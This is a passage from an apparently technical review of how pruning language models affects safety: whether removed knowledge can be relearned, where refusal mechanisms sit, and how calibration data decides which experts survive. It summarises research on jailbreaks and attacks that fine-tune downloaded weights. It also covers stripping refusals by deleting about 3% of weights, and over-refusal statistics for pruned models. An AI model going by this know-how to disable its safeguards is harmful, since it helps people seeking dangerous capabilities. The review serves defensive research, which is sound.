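A model may also need broad knowledge to see that a request is harmful. Someone who knows no chemistry might not notice that a list of ingredients makes a poison. Several researchers have made this argument about training data. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, warn that removing harmful text from the data makes a model less able to recognise such content and respond properly. They let the model read harmful passages but train it to predict only the harmless text that follows. Their models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrite harmful text to explain its dangers, partly to avoid leaving gaps in the model's knowledge.

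Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the objection using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 1.8 billion weights on web text with the medical tokens removed, then taught them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. These models refused new medical questions twice as often as a model trained on the unfiltered text, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. But when they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

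They think the first result occurs because a model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse a whole subject. Probes separated medical from non-medical text about as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but were worse in the filtered models at separating neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model with little knowledge of chemistry might learn to refuse all chemistry questions, but would struggle to refuse only the dangerous ones.

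O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that the effect of filtering training data on safety depends on what is removed. Earlier teams had found that filtering out toxic text could leave a model less resistant to some attacks, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues had better results when they filtered out text related to biological weapons. They speculate that a model needs to understand harm to resist general tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, but can do without precise scientific facts. They also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous facts that someone supplies in the prompt.

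Recognising the broad category of a request may take little knowledge. *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (2024) reports that classifiers built on the middle layers of small models identified unsafe content better than GPT-4o, a much larger general model, sometimes after only 20 training examples. Harder cases may need expertise, since *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues that a specialised model uses the same knowledge to do its job and to judge what is unsafe in its field. If so, a model pruned for code could still be fairly good at recognising malicious software but become poor at recognising unsafe chemistry requests.

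However, models don't always refuse the harmful requests they understand. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images and sound as well as text. They refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. Google's Gemini recognised that a user wanted to film someone secretly and still suggested where to hide the camera.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion weights gave fewer harmful answers in languages they understood less well. The models could identify the aim of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but of at most 48.4% in any of four less widely used languages. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in those languages. But compared with English, a smaller share of the harmless answers were genuine refusals and a larger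 share were failed answers. The models did less harm because they misunderstood the requests, and that protection would disappear if the user switched to English.

None of these studies tested a model that had lost knowledge through pruning. The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, but they trained their models to refuse after removing the knowledge, a step that companies often skip. Without that training, a model that lacks the knowledge may still answer. One of their filtered models told a user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. That answer counts against *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues that a model trained on a single field is less likely to give confident wrong answers outside it.

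*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends deciding in advance which requests a narrow model can handle and passing the others to a broader model or a person. The narrow model would then only have to detect that a request is outside its field, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest this is the easier task. But the company would still have to pay for the broader model or the person, which would take up part of the saving that led it to prune.

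## Whether a capability cut for cost is gone for safety purposes

A pruned coding model that scores badly on chemistry questions may have lost its knowledge of chemistry, or it may only have become worse at using that knowledge. The difference hardly matters for cutting costs, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the low score as a safeguard, because knowledge still in the weights can become usable again.

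### Two optimisation problems

Let θ be the weights of the original model and θ′ those of the pruned one. Let L be the loss, a measure of error that is low when a model does a task well. A company that prunes to save money is roughly trying to

minimise size(θ′)

while keeping L_wanted(θ′) ≤ L_wanted(θ) + t

where t is the extra error it will tolerate. For a coding assistant, the wanted tasks are coding tasks. Chemistry doesn't appear anywhere in the problem, so a solution can include any amount of it. In theory, the smallest possible coding model would have no room for chemistry it didn't need, but actual pruning stops well short of that, as the science knowledge left in Pei and colleagues' coding version of DeepSeek-R1 shows.

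A developer who wants to remove chemistry for safety has a different problem:

maximise the minimum over A of L_unwanted(A(θ′))

while keeping L_wanted(θ′) ≤ L_wanted(θ) + t

Here A stands for anything an attacker can do to the model within some budget, including leaving it unchanged, and A(θ′) is the model that results. Taking the minimum assumes that the attacker makes the best available choice. The model therefore has to stay bad at chemistry even after someone tries to restore that ability. Its size doesn't matter, so it may be as large as the original.

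The answer depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Users of a hosted model can usually only send it prompts, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measure resistance to further training by how much of it an attacker needs:

R(θ′) = the smallest number of training tokens after which L_unwanted ≤ L_unwanted(reference)

The reference is a comparable model with nothing removed; for a pruned model, the natural choice is the original. Two models can do equally badly on a chemistry test today but have very different values of R.

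| | Cutting for cost | Cutting for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A smaller model that still does its job | An unwanted ability that stays low after attempts to restore it |
| Guards against | High hardware bills | People who want the ability and may have the weights |
| Evidence needed | Scores on the wanted tasks | Scores on the unwanted task, before and after an attack |
| Cost of an error | A worse product, which the company can replace | Help for someone dangerous, from weights that nobody can recall once others have downloaded them |

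### A coding model with low chemistry scores

Suppose a company deletes half the experts from a coding model. The model's coding score falls from 64% to 62%, and its score on four-option chemistry questions falls from 70% to 34%. The company can conclude that the pruning worked, since the model is half the size and codes nearly as well. It would have concluded the same if the chemistry score had stayed at 70%.

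A safety evaluator would first correct for chance, which gives a retention of (34 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 20%. The evaluator can conclude that the model, as it stands, is much worse at chemistry questions of this type, which is useful to know about a hosted model. But a general chemistry test may reveal little about the few facts a poisoner would need, and the model could retain those facts despite a low average score.

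The score also doesn't show what caused the loss. The deleted experts may have held the facts, or the facts may survive in other experts that the router no longer uses well. The model may instead have become bad at multiple-choice questions on any subject. Tests on other subjects and in other formats would help distinguish these explanations.

The most informative test is whether the pruned model relearns chemistry faster than a similar model that never learned any. If the same training takes the pruned model to 65% and the comparison model to 40%, most of the knowledge probably survived pruning. If both reach 40%, the knowledge is probably gone, although an attacker could still teach it to the model again.

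### Pruning to remove an ability

Researchers have also used pruning for the second purpose, to make a model forget something. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used two collections of text: a forget set that represents the ability to remove, and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. They gave each neuron the score

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

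where importance is the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, 2% at a time, and recalculated the scores after each step because other parts of a model sometimes take over the work of a deleted part.

Selective pruning and pruning for cost can make opposite choices. Suppose one neuron has an importance of 0.1 for both code and chemistry, while another has an importance of 0.5 for code and 5 for chemistry. A method that scores neurons only by their importance for code deletes the first and keeps the second. Selective pruning to remove chemistry divides each neuron's importance for chemistry by its importance for code, which gives scores of about 1 and 10, so it deletes the second. A model pruned for cost can therefore keep a neuron that is very important for chemistry because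 it is slightly useful for code.

Pochinkov and Schoots chose coding as a harmless ability to remove. In OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, they cut accuracy at predicting code by about 80%, but accuracy on general text also fell by about 20%. A lighter cut reduced coding accuracy by about 35% and general accuracy by 5%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. That is discouraging for safety, since dangerous knowledge is often closely related to legitimate knowledge.

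Separation also worked better in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, than in Pythia, which was trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour instead of hiding it, but they did not retrain the pruned models to test this, because of the expense. Their results therefore address the safety problem only for attackers who do not change the weights.

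### Pruning away unsafe answers

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* makes a similar comparison, but its target is unsafe answers instead of a skill. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains much smaller networks that could do its job. The researchers collected safe and unsafe answers from the model itself. They scored each weight using a version of Wanda that counts activations only while the model is answering, then divided the score for unsafe answers by the score for safe ones. They deleted weights in stages until at least 3% were gone, choosing between candidate models at each stage by

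L = loss on safe answers − loss on unsafe answers

A low value means that the model finds safe answers likely and unsafe ones unlikely. (The paper describes keeping the candidates with the highest values, presumably a slip, since that would do the reverse.)

The table shows each model before and after pruning. An automated judge rated the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Quality of ordinary answers |
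|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, further tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe answers became much rarer in all six models, but ordinary answers got worse, and five of the six refused more harmless requests. Mistral-7B became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so the drop in unsafe answers wasn't only a result of refusing everything more readily. The paper reports that refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Together with Mistral-7B's over-refusal rates, this gives a d′ (a measure of how well the model separates the two kinds of request)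 of about 0.9 before pruning and 1.6 afterwards.

The pruned model behaved more safely, but this is weak evidence that it lost any ability to cause harm. It predicted the text of harmful prompts about as well as the original did, but assigned lower probability to the opening words of an unsafe answer and higher probability to those of a refusal. Four automated jailbreaks succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time against the original Mistral-7B, and still succeeded between 0.7% and 21.8% of the time against the pruned version. The researchers did not test whether further training would bring back the unsafe answers.

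### A small set of weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked more closely at what such pruning removes. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and scored each weight by

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where W is the weight and L is the loss on those answers. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should raise the loss, so the weight helps to produce harmful answers. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that were also among the most important for ordinary instructions.

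Deleting only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights substantially reduced harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights, far too few to save any money. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights chosen using only examples of malware, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The weights involved in different kinds of harmful answers overlapped considerably, but hardly overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

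Pruning did more than make the models refuse more often. Orgad and colleagues graded the models' answers to harmful requests that had been kept out of the pruning data, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Under an attack that disabled its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.67 before pruning and 0.35 afterwards. Many of the pruned models' answers to such requests were incoherent.

Safety training seems to make these weights separable. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to five points in trivia accuracy allowed, pruning reduced harmful answers by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 12% in a version of Mistral-7B that had no explicit safety training. These figures probably overstate the effect, because they come from the requests used to tune the method. Model size also mattered in the Qwen2.5 family, where Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability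 at 1.5 billion weights and separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. The small models that companies want for phones may therefore be the hardest to prune this way.

In the experiment most relevant to the coding model, Orgad and colleagues tried, as a control, to remove factual knowledge by the same method. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They could not remove the facts separately, which suggests that factual knowledge depends on weights that do many other things. A developer who prunes away much of a model's chemistry to cut costs has therefore probably damaged other abilities too, and if most of those abilities remain, some of the chemistry may remain as well.

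The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned to prevent harmful answers kept much of their knowledge and could still explain why a request was harmful. Training them on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although a judge model rated many of these less useful than answers from unpruned models with the same training. Some of the restored answers were laid out like harmful answers but lacked the substance.

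Ordinary training, which a company might do for unrelated reasons, affected the pruned models differently. After fine-tuning on the everyday instructions in Dolly, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.04 for harmfulness, against 0.30 for the unpruned model after the same training. The pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.15, against 0.22 for the unpruned model, so most of the advantage from pruning had disappeared.

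Even this very selective pruning had side effects that a general test could miss. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues suggest this happened because financial advice is close to topics that models learn to refuse.

### Abilities that return

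An early experiment showed that a pruned model can recover quickly. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, to find names in text. They then deleted the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's score on the whole task, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it returned to 0.915. The concept had moved, partly to earlier layers and partly to neurons that had already represented something similar.

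The experiment is only limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because Lo and colleagues had originally taught DistilBERT the task in three passes through the data, and recovering in two isn't much faster. But it does show that deleting half of a network's neurons, including those most important for a concept, doesn't stop the rest from learning that concept again. Random deletion didn't prevent this either. A similar model, DistilGPT2, recovered more slowly after losing random neurons, but it slightly exceeded its original score after eight passes.

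Larger models have regained knowledge after unlearning, which usually adjusts weights instead of deleting them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained 11 of the resulting models by a fixed amount.

| Effect of the unlearning method | Number of methods | Accuracy regained |
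|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | 3 | Less than 1 point |
| Changes mostly within the subject and its neighbours | 5 | 6 to 30 points |
| Damage to the whole model | 3 | 0 to 1 point |

With RMU, a widely used method in the middle group, 27 points came back, which appears to be nearly everything it had removed. The models in the last row regained little because they had collapsed, so their small gains don't show that they are more secure. Their perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text was hundreds or thousands of times higher than before.

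A model pruned for code may fall between the last two groups, since it can work well on code and be badly damaged elsewhere. If it relearns chemistry slowly, the chemistry might be gone, or the model might have become slow to learn anything outside programming. An evaluator could check by teaching it an unrelated subject, such as history, with the same amount of training. Slow progress in both subjects would point to general damage, which is a poor safeguard if an attacker has the resources to repair it.

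*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers one explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns so easily. Unlearning methods mainly alter the dominant components of a model's internal vectors, roughly the directions in which the vectors vary most, and further training easily reverses those changes. A method that targets the minor components resisted recovery better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports a method that slows recovery compared with common ones, but it still falls short of retraining the model without the unwanted data.

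Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then recovered it after training on descriptions of the characters. In another case, training on chemistry brought back knowledge of business. The paper finds that similar sentence structure can matter more than similar subject matter, because training on similarly structured text moves the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would. A company that heals a pruned model, or a customer who fine-tunes it, could therefore accidentally restore what was removed. Even quantisation has restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, according to earlier work cited by Ataee and Triantafillou.

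It is uncertain whether these results carry over to pruning done to cut costs. Unlearning leaves all the weights in place, so a small adjustment may be enough to undo it. Deleting experts removes their weights, along with any fact stored only in those weights. But experts overlap, and neurons often serve several skills, so the remaining weights may hold much of the same information. This seems to have happened in many of the small networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned. None of the relearning studies described here tested a large mixture-of-experts model pruned to save money, so a developer has no good basis for assuming that R is high.

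### Abilities the model never learned

Filtering the training data keeps much of the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and it resists restoration better than unlearning does. In Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical knowledge, a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU needed a third fewer tokens to recover it than a model trained without medical documents, and one-thirteenth as many as a model trained with individual medical tokens removed. The gap widened as models grew.

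Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by adding regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many thousands of medical tokens each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

| Weights in the model | Filtered documents | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents, then RMU | Filtered documents with suppression |
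|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the training needed by about 20, while unlearning after training increased it by only about half. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that Glarou and Jaggi used to train that model. The measure is also narrow, because a model can predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model does without answering medical questions as well. On those questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the model trained on filtered documents, even at the end of the longest attack.

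*Deep Ignorance* found much greater resistance for knowledge related to biological weapons. Its filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of adversarial training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms, since longer training would cost little. They think good training material might be a bigger obstacle, because it could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

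A company that prunes someone else's model can't filter the data that model was trained on, but it can choose a model whose developer did, such as one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Deleting experts can't teach the model the filtered material, but healing (the training done after pruning) could, if the company's training text includes it.

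## Whether refusals sit in parts that pruning can remove

Pruning can remove a model's refusals, just as it can remove its knowledge of chemistry, by deleting the weights they depend on. If refusals depend on a few separable parts that do little else, a company could delete those parts by accident while the model's coding scores stayed high, or keep them on purpose using almost no extra memory. If refusals depend on weights throughout the network that also do other work, they should fade along with general ability, and a drop in ordinary test scores would give some warning.

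Let R be the set of weights that matter for refusing and D the set that pruning deletes. A company needs to know

share of refusal weights lost = |R ∩ D| / |R|

where |R ∩ D| is the number of weights in both sets. Suppose R is 3% of a model with 8 billion weights, or 240 million. A method that deletes half the model without regard to refusals would remove about 120 million of them. It would remove fewer if those weights also help with code, and more if they don't. Researchers have mostly tried to find R, and few have compared it with D.

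### A direction in the model's activity

The best-known result about where refusals sit is the refusal direction described earlier, which concerns a model's internal activity, not its weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they strengthened it in Google's Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

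Every layer adds to the same vector, so weights in any layer can push it along the refusal direction. The finding therefore doesn't show that refusals occupy a small part of the network. Pruning can weaken the parts that produce the direction or the parts that respond to it, but it can't delete the direction itself.

Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some involved harmful requests, such as help with crimes, while others involved requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or assumed it has a body. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma, and a few pairs were nearly unrelated. The safety-related directions resembled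 one another more than they resembled the rest, so the disagreement with Arditi and colleagues is smaller than it first appears.

Although the 11 directions differed, strengthening any of them had much the same effect. Gemma declined at least 92% of the prompts it should have declined and at least 93% of the harmless ones, so it refused more without getting better at telling the two apart. Changing the direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, which might include a warning about illegality or a reminder that the model isn't human.

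Joad and colleagues then applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into simpler features, to Gemma and Llama. They found that all 11 kinds of declining shared a small core of features, while many other features served only one or a few kinds. Pruning that damages the core should weaken every kind of refusal. Damage to a specialised feature might affect only one kind, such as refusals to give unqualified medical advice, and testing with a general set of harmful requests might not reveal it.

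### What pruning does to the direction

In their study of compressed models, Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models are less safe than quantised ones because pruning changes the refusal direction, while quantisation hardly changes it.

The researchers' own figures for different pruned models fit that explanation poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had refusal directions about equally far from the original, with cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.34. Yet when adversarial text was added to harmful requests, one version failed to refuse 13% of them and the other 35%. The safer version had been pruned with Wanda, using examples of refusals as calibration data, while the other had been pruned by removing its smallest weights. A third version, pruned with Wanda on general instructions, stayed closer to the original at 0.54 but failed to refuse 24%. In Llama-3, too, the version whose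 direction had moved further was the safer of the two. A changed direction shows that pruning has disturbed the refusal mechanism, but the size of the change is a poor guide to how much safety the model has lost.

The original refusal direction still has some influence in a pruned model. Chhabra and Khalili strengthened it in one layer of the Llama-2 version they pruned on general instructions. Failures under adversarial text fell by 41%, to about 14% of requests, and scores on five ordinary tests changed by no more than a point.

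### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 Chat for weights that mattered for refusing but much less for ordinary answers. About 3% of the weights met that description. Without them, the smaller model complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six language tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

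The model's score on those six tests fell from 58% to 50%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model lost nearly two fifths of its advantage over guessing, and Wei and colleagues are generous in describing its general ability as mostly preserved. Pruning still reduced refusals far more than general ability, so the two are partly separable.

In the same study, when Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, including any that also mattered for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. When they instead removed the weights that mattered least for refusing, accuracy remained largely stable and the model became slightly more resistant to attack. Keeping the weights needed for refusing therefore also keeps much of what the model needs for other tasks. This makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can judge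 it harmful.

To measure the overlap in each layer, the researchers took the top 5% of weights for refusing and the top 5% for ordinary answers, and calculated the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index divides the number of weights the two groups share by the number in at least one group. Identical groups score 1. Two unrelated groups of this size would share about 0.25% of all weights by chance and score roughly 0.03. The overlap was lower in the feed-forward networks than in attention, so refusals are easier to separate from other abilities in the feed-forward networks. This is a concern for expert pruning, which deletes only feed-forward weights.

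Protecting the weights that matter most for refusing may not be enough if a company trains the model afterwards. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on 100 everyday instructions, and it then complied with 94% of the harmful requests they tested. The figure was the same when they kept the most important weights fixed, nearly half of the total, and it was still 89% when they fixed about two thirds. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

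### Copying refusals into another model

Deleting part of a model can stop refusals simply because it breaks the model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, avoided this problem by adding refusals instead. They used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models in each pair had the same design, but only one had been safety-trained. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and checked by hand whether it now refused.

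The largest test used a pair of models based on Alibaba's Qwen, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The safety-trained model had refused all 200 prompts, and the other model had answered them.

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
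| Everything in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Feed-forward in layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusals depend mainly on the feed-forward networks. In smaller tests on both pairs, copying these networks restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention. But in the Qwen pair they also have roughly seven times as many weights as attention, which is close to the ratio of refusals restored (61 to 8), so attention may matter about as much per weight. For a company that deletes feed-forward weights, however, the total effect matters, and the feed-forward networks accounted for most of the restored refusals.

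The copied feed-forward weights also caused over-refusal. The model that received them refused a third of the harmless prompts, so a developer who spares these weights when pruning might preserve excessive caution along with useful refusals.

The evidence for the middle of the network is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward networks into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination, adding one block at a time. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but the first choice is only the block that does best alone, and the margins were tiny. In the larger test, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20–23 produced 11. On one set of 30 prompts, no single block from the Llama-based pair produced any refusals, so a tie-breaking rule that counted other safe answers decided the order.

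The two pairs also differ in which half of the network matters more for refusals. In the Qwen pair, the second half accounted for more refusals than the first. In the Llama pair, copying the first half produced 18 refusals on one set of 30 prompts, while copying the second half produced none. A developer can't assume that a layer that matters for refusals in one model also matters in another.

Some refusals apparently need the attention and feed-forward weights to work together. Copying the attention weights alone produced 8 refusals and copying the feed-forward weights alone produced 61, so at least 31 of the 100 harmful prompts were refused in neither case. Copying both would nearly recreate the safety-trained model, which had refused all 100.

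Blocks of layers interact too. In the Llama pair, seven of the eight feed-forward blocks produced 12 refusals out of 30, and adding the remaining block raised that to 21, although it had produced none by itself. Adding a block could also reduce refusals. In the Qwen pair's larger test, six blocks produced 64 refusals and all seven produced 61. That difference is small enough to be chance, but on an earlier set of 30 prompts, going from six blocks to seven reduced refusals from 24 to 19.

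These interactions make it hard to predict what pruning will do. A developer who deletes one block at a time and finds no change in refusals can't conclude that deleting several together is safe. Zong and colleagues suggest training models to store refusals more redundantly, so that losing a few parts would matter less.

### Whether ordinary pruning hits those parts

Researchers have found that refusals can depend heavily on small parts of a model, but they chose those parts because of their link to refusals. A company that prunes to cut costs chooses parts that contribute little to the task it uses the model for, and these may hardly overlap with the parts the researchers chose.

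An operator can remove much of a model's computation without removing what its refusals depend on, and this is clearest in mixture-of-experts models. *SAFEX* (2025) reports that a dozen of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B account for a measurable share of the model's refusals. Yet the same model became no less safe when Potraghloo and colleagues made it skip a quarter of its usual experts for each token.

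Three other models in that study did become less safe, so an operator can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts for the prompt and the first token of the answer, and fewer after that, at most 0.9 points of the increase in harmful answers remained. What happens at the very start largely determines whether the model refuses. A pruned model lacks its deleted experts throughout, including then.

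Wei and colleagues' 3% figure also doesn't settle whether scattered pruning removes refusals. Their search excluded only the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, so the weights it identified could still rank well above the bottom half, which a company deletes at 50% sparsity.

A fall in refusals after ordinary pruning doesn't prove that the pruning hit parts specific to refusal. Dhoka and colleagues deleted layers from small models, which then refused far less often. But the models also lost nearly all their ability in maths and function calling, so general damage could explain much of the fall in refusals.

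### Measuring the overlap

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, come closest to measuring the overlap between the weights that refusals depend on and the weights that pruning removes. They used Wanda to delete half the weights in the language part of six models that process both images and text, each with 7 to 11 billion weights. Their calibration data contained only harmless examples. The share of unsafe answers rose in all six models, by about 3 to 15 percentage points.

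The results for Qwen2-VL, one of the six, show whether refusals and general ability decline together. The general score in the table is the average of two tests of image and document understanding.

| Weights deleted | Unsafe answers | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 85.9% |
| 40% | 10.7% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 76.1% |
| 60% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Refusals and general ability declined at different rates. Between 40% and 50% sparsity, the rate of unsafe answers doubled while the general score fell by less than seven points. The next increase in sparsity destroyed much of the model's general ability but raised the rate of unsafe answers by only five points. If refusals depended on exactly the same weights as everything else, the two measures should have moved more closely together.

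Li and colleagues then restored a tiny number of deleted weights that they had identified as important for refusing. In Qwen2-VL, restoring fewer than two in every million deleted weights reduced unsafe answers from 22.2% to 16.8%, recovering about a third of the lost safety. The same method recovered between 15% and 37% of the loss in four of the other models, and slightly more than the full loss in the last one, which had lost only three points. Ordinary pruning had therefore deleted some weights that the models' safety depended on.

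The experiment doesn't show that those weights served only refusals. Li and colleagues deliberately restored weights that were also of some general use, and Qwen2-VL's general score rose by about a point. At 60% sparsity, the same repair raised the general score by 15 points and reduced unsafe answers by only 1.4. Part of the safety gain may come from the model working better overall. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen deleted weights would help separate the two explanations.

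The results for text-only models add little evidence because restoring weights had such a small effect. Pruning raised unsafe answers from 0% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring weights lowered these rates to 4% and 19%, which is only two and four fewer unsafe answers out of 100 test requests.

Li and colleagues also found evidence that location matters. For each of the six image models, they measured how much disabling single attention heads changed its response to harmful requests, then added up the results. The models with the highest totals generally lost the most safety when pruned, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Six models, several of them closely related, are too few to establish a rule. But developers can calculate this total before pruning, so they might be able to use it to identify the models most at risk.

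Li and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, calculated Jaccard indices, which compare the most important weights for refusing with those for ordinary answers. None of these results shows what share of the refusal weights pruning deletes.

For expert pruning, even that comparison is missing. *RAZOR* (2026), which describes another method of choosing experts to delete, warns that removing experts can change safety-related responses even when task scores hold up, but it does not measure this. A method that deleted half the experts without regard to refusals would remove about six of the dozen in Qwen3-30B on average. A method that chooses experts based only on code could remove all of them or none. Researchers could count the overlap directly for some models, because eight pruned models released with *RAZOR* come with lists of the experts kept.

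## Whether calibration data decides if refusals survive

A pruning method that uses only code to choose which experts to keep may be especially likely to delete those that matter for refusals. Code contains no harmful requests, so the model refuses nothing during scoring, and experts that only help it refuse get no credit. If this is why pruned models refuse less, adding some refusals to the calibration text would be an easy fix. The number needed depends on the scoring rule.

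### An invented layer with four experts

In this made-up example, a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router picks two of them for each token. A developer wants to delete one expert. D matters mainly for refusals. The developer first scores the experts on 10,000 tokens of code, then adds 200 tokens of refusals, which the router sends to A and D. "Contribution" means router weight times output size, which REAP averages over the tokens an expert handles.

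| Expert | Tokens handled, code only | Average contribution, code only | Tokens handled, refusals added | Average contribution, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 2.0 | 9,200 | 2.0 |
| B | 7,000 | 1.5 | 7,000 | 1.5 |
| C | 3,900 | 0.8 | 3,900 | 0.8 |
| D | 100 | 0.3 | 300 | 2.1 |

When the calibration data contains only code, pruning by frequency and REAP both delete expert D. D's average contribution is 0.3 over 100 code tokens and 3.0 over 200 refusal tokens. Adding the refusals to the calibration data therefore raises its overall average to (100 × 0.3 + 200 × 3.0) / 300 = 2.1, and REAP deletes C instead. Pruning by frequency still deletes D, because D handles far fewer tokens than any other expert.

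Frequency would spare D only if the developer added more than 3,800 tokens of refusals, over a quarter of the calibration text. REAP needs just 23. Its score for D is

score = p × 3.0 + (1 − p) × 0.3

where p is the share of D's own tokens that come from refusals. The score passes C's 0.8 once p exceeds about 19%, however small a part of the whole text the refusals are.

REAP therefore protects a rarely used specialist well, but it is less good at protecting an expert that also does routine work. If D handled 2,000 code tokens instead of 100, at the same low contribution, the 200 refusal tokens would raise its score to only 0.55 and REAP would delete it. The developer would need 455 refusal tokens to keep it. If the calibration text never activates an expert, its score is zero because REAP has nothing to average.

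### Calibration text and the abilities that survive

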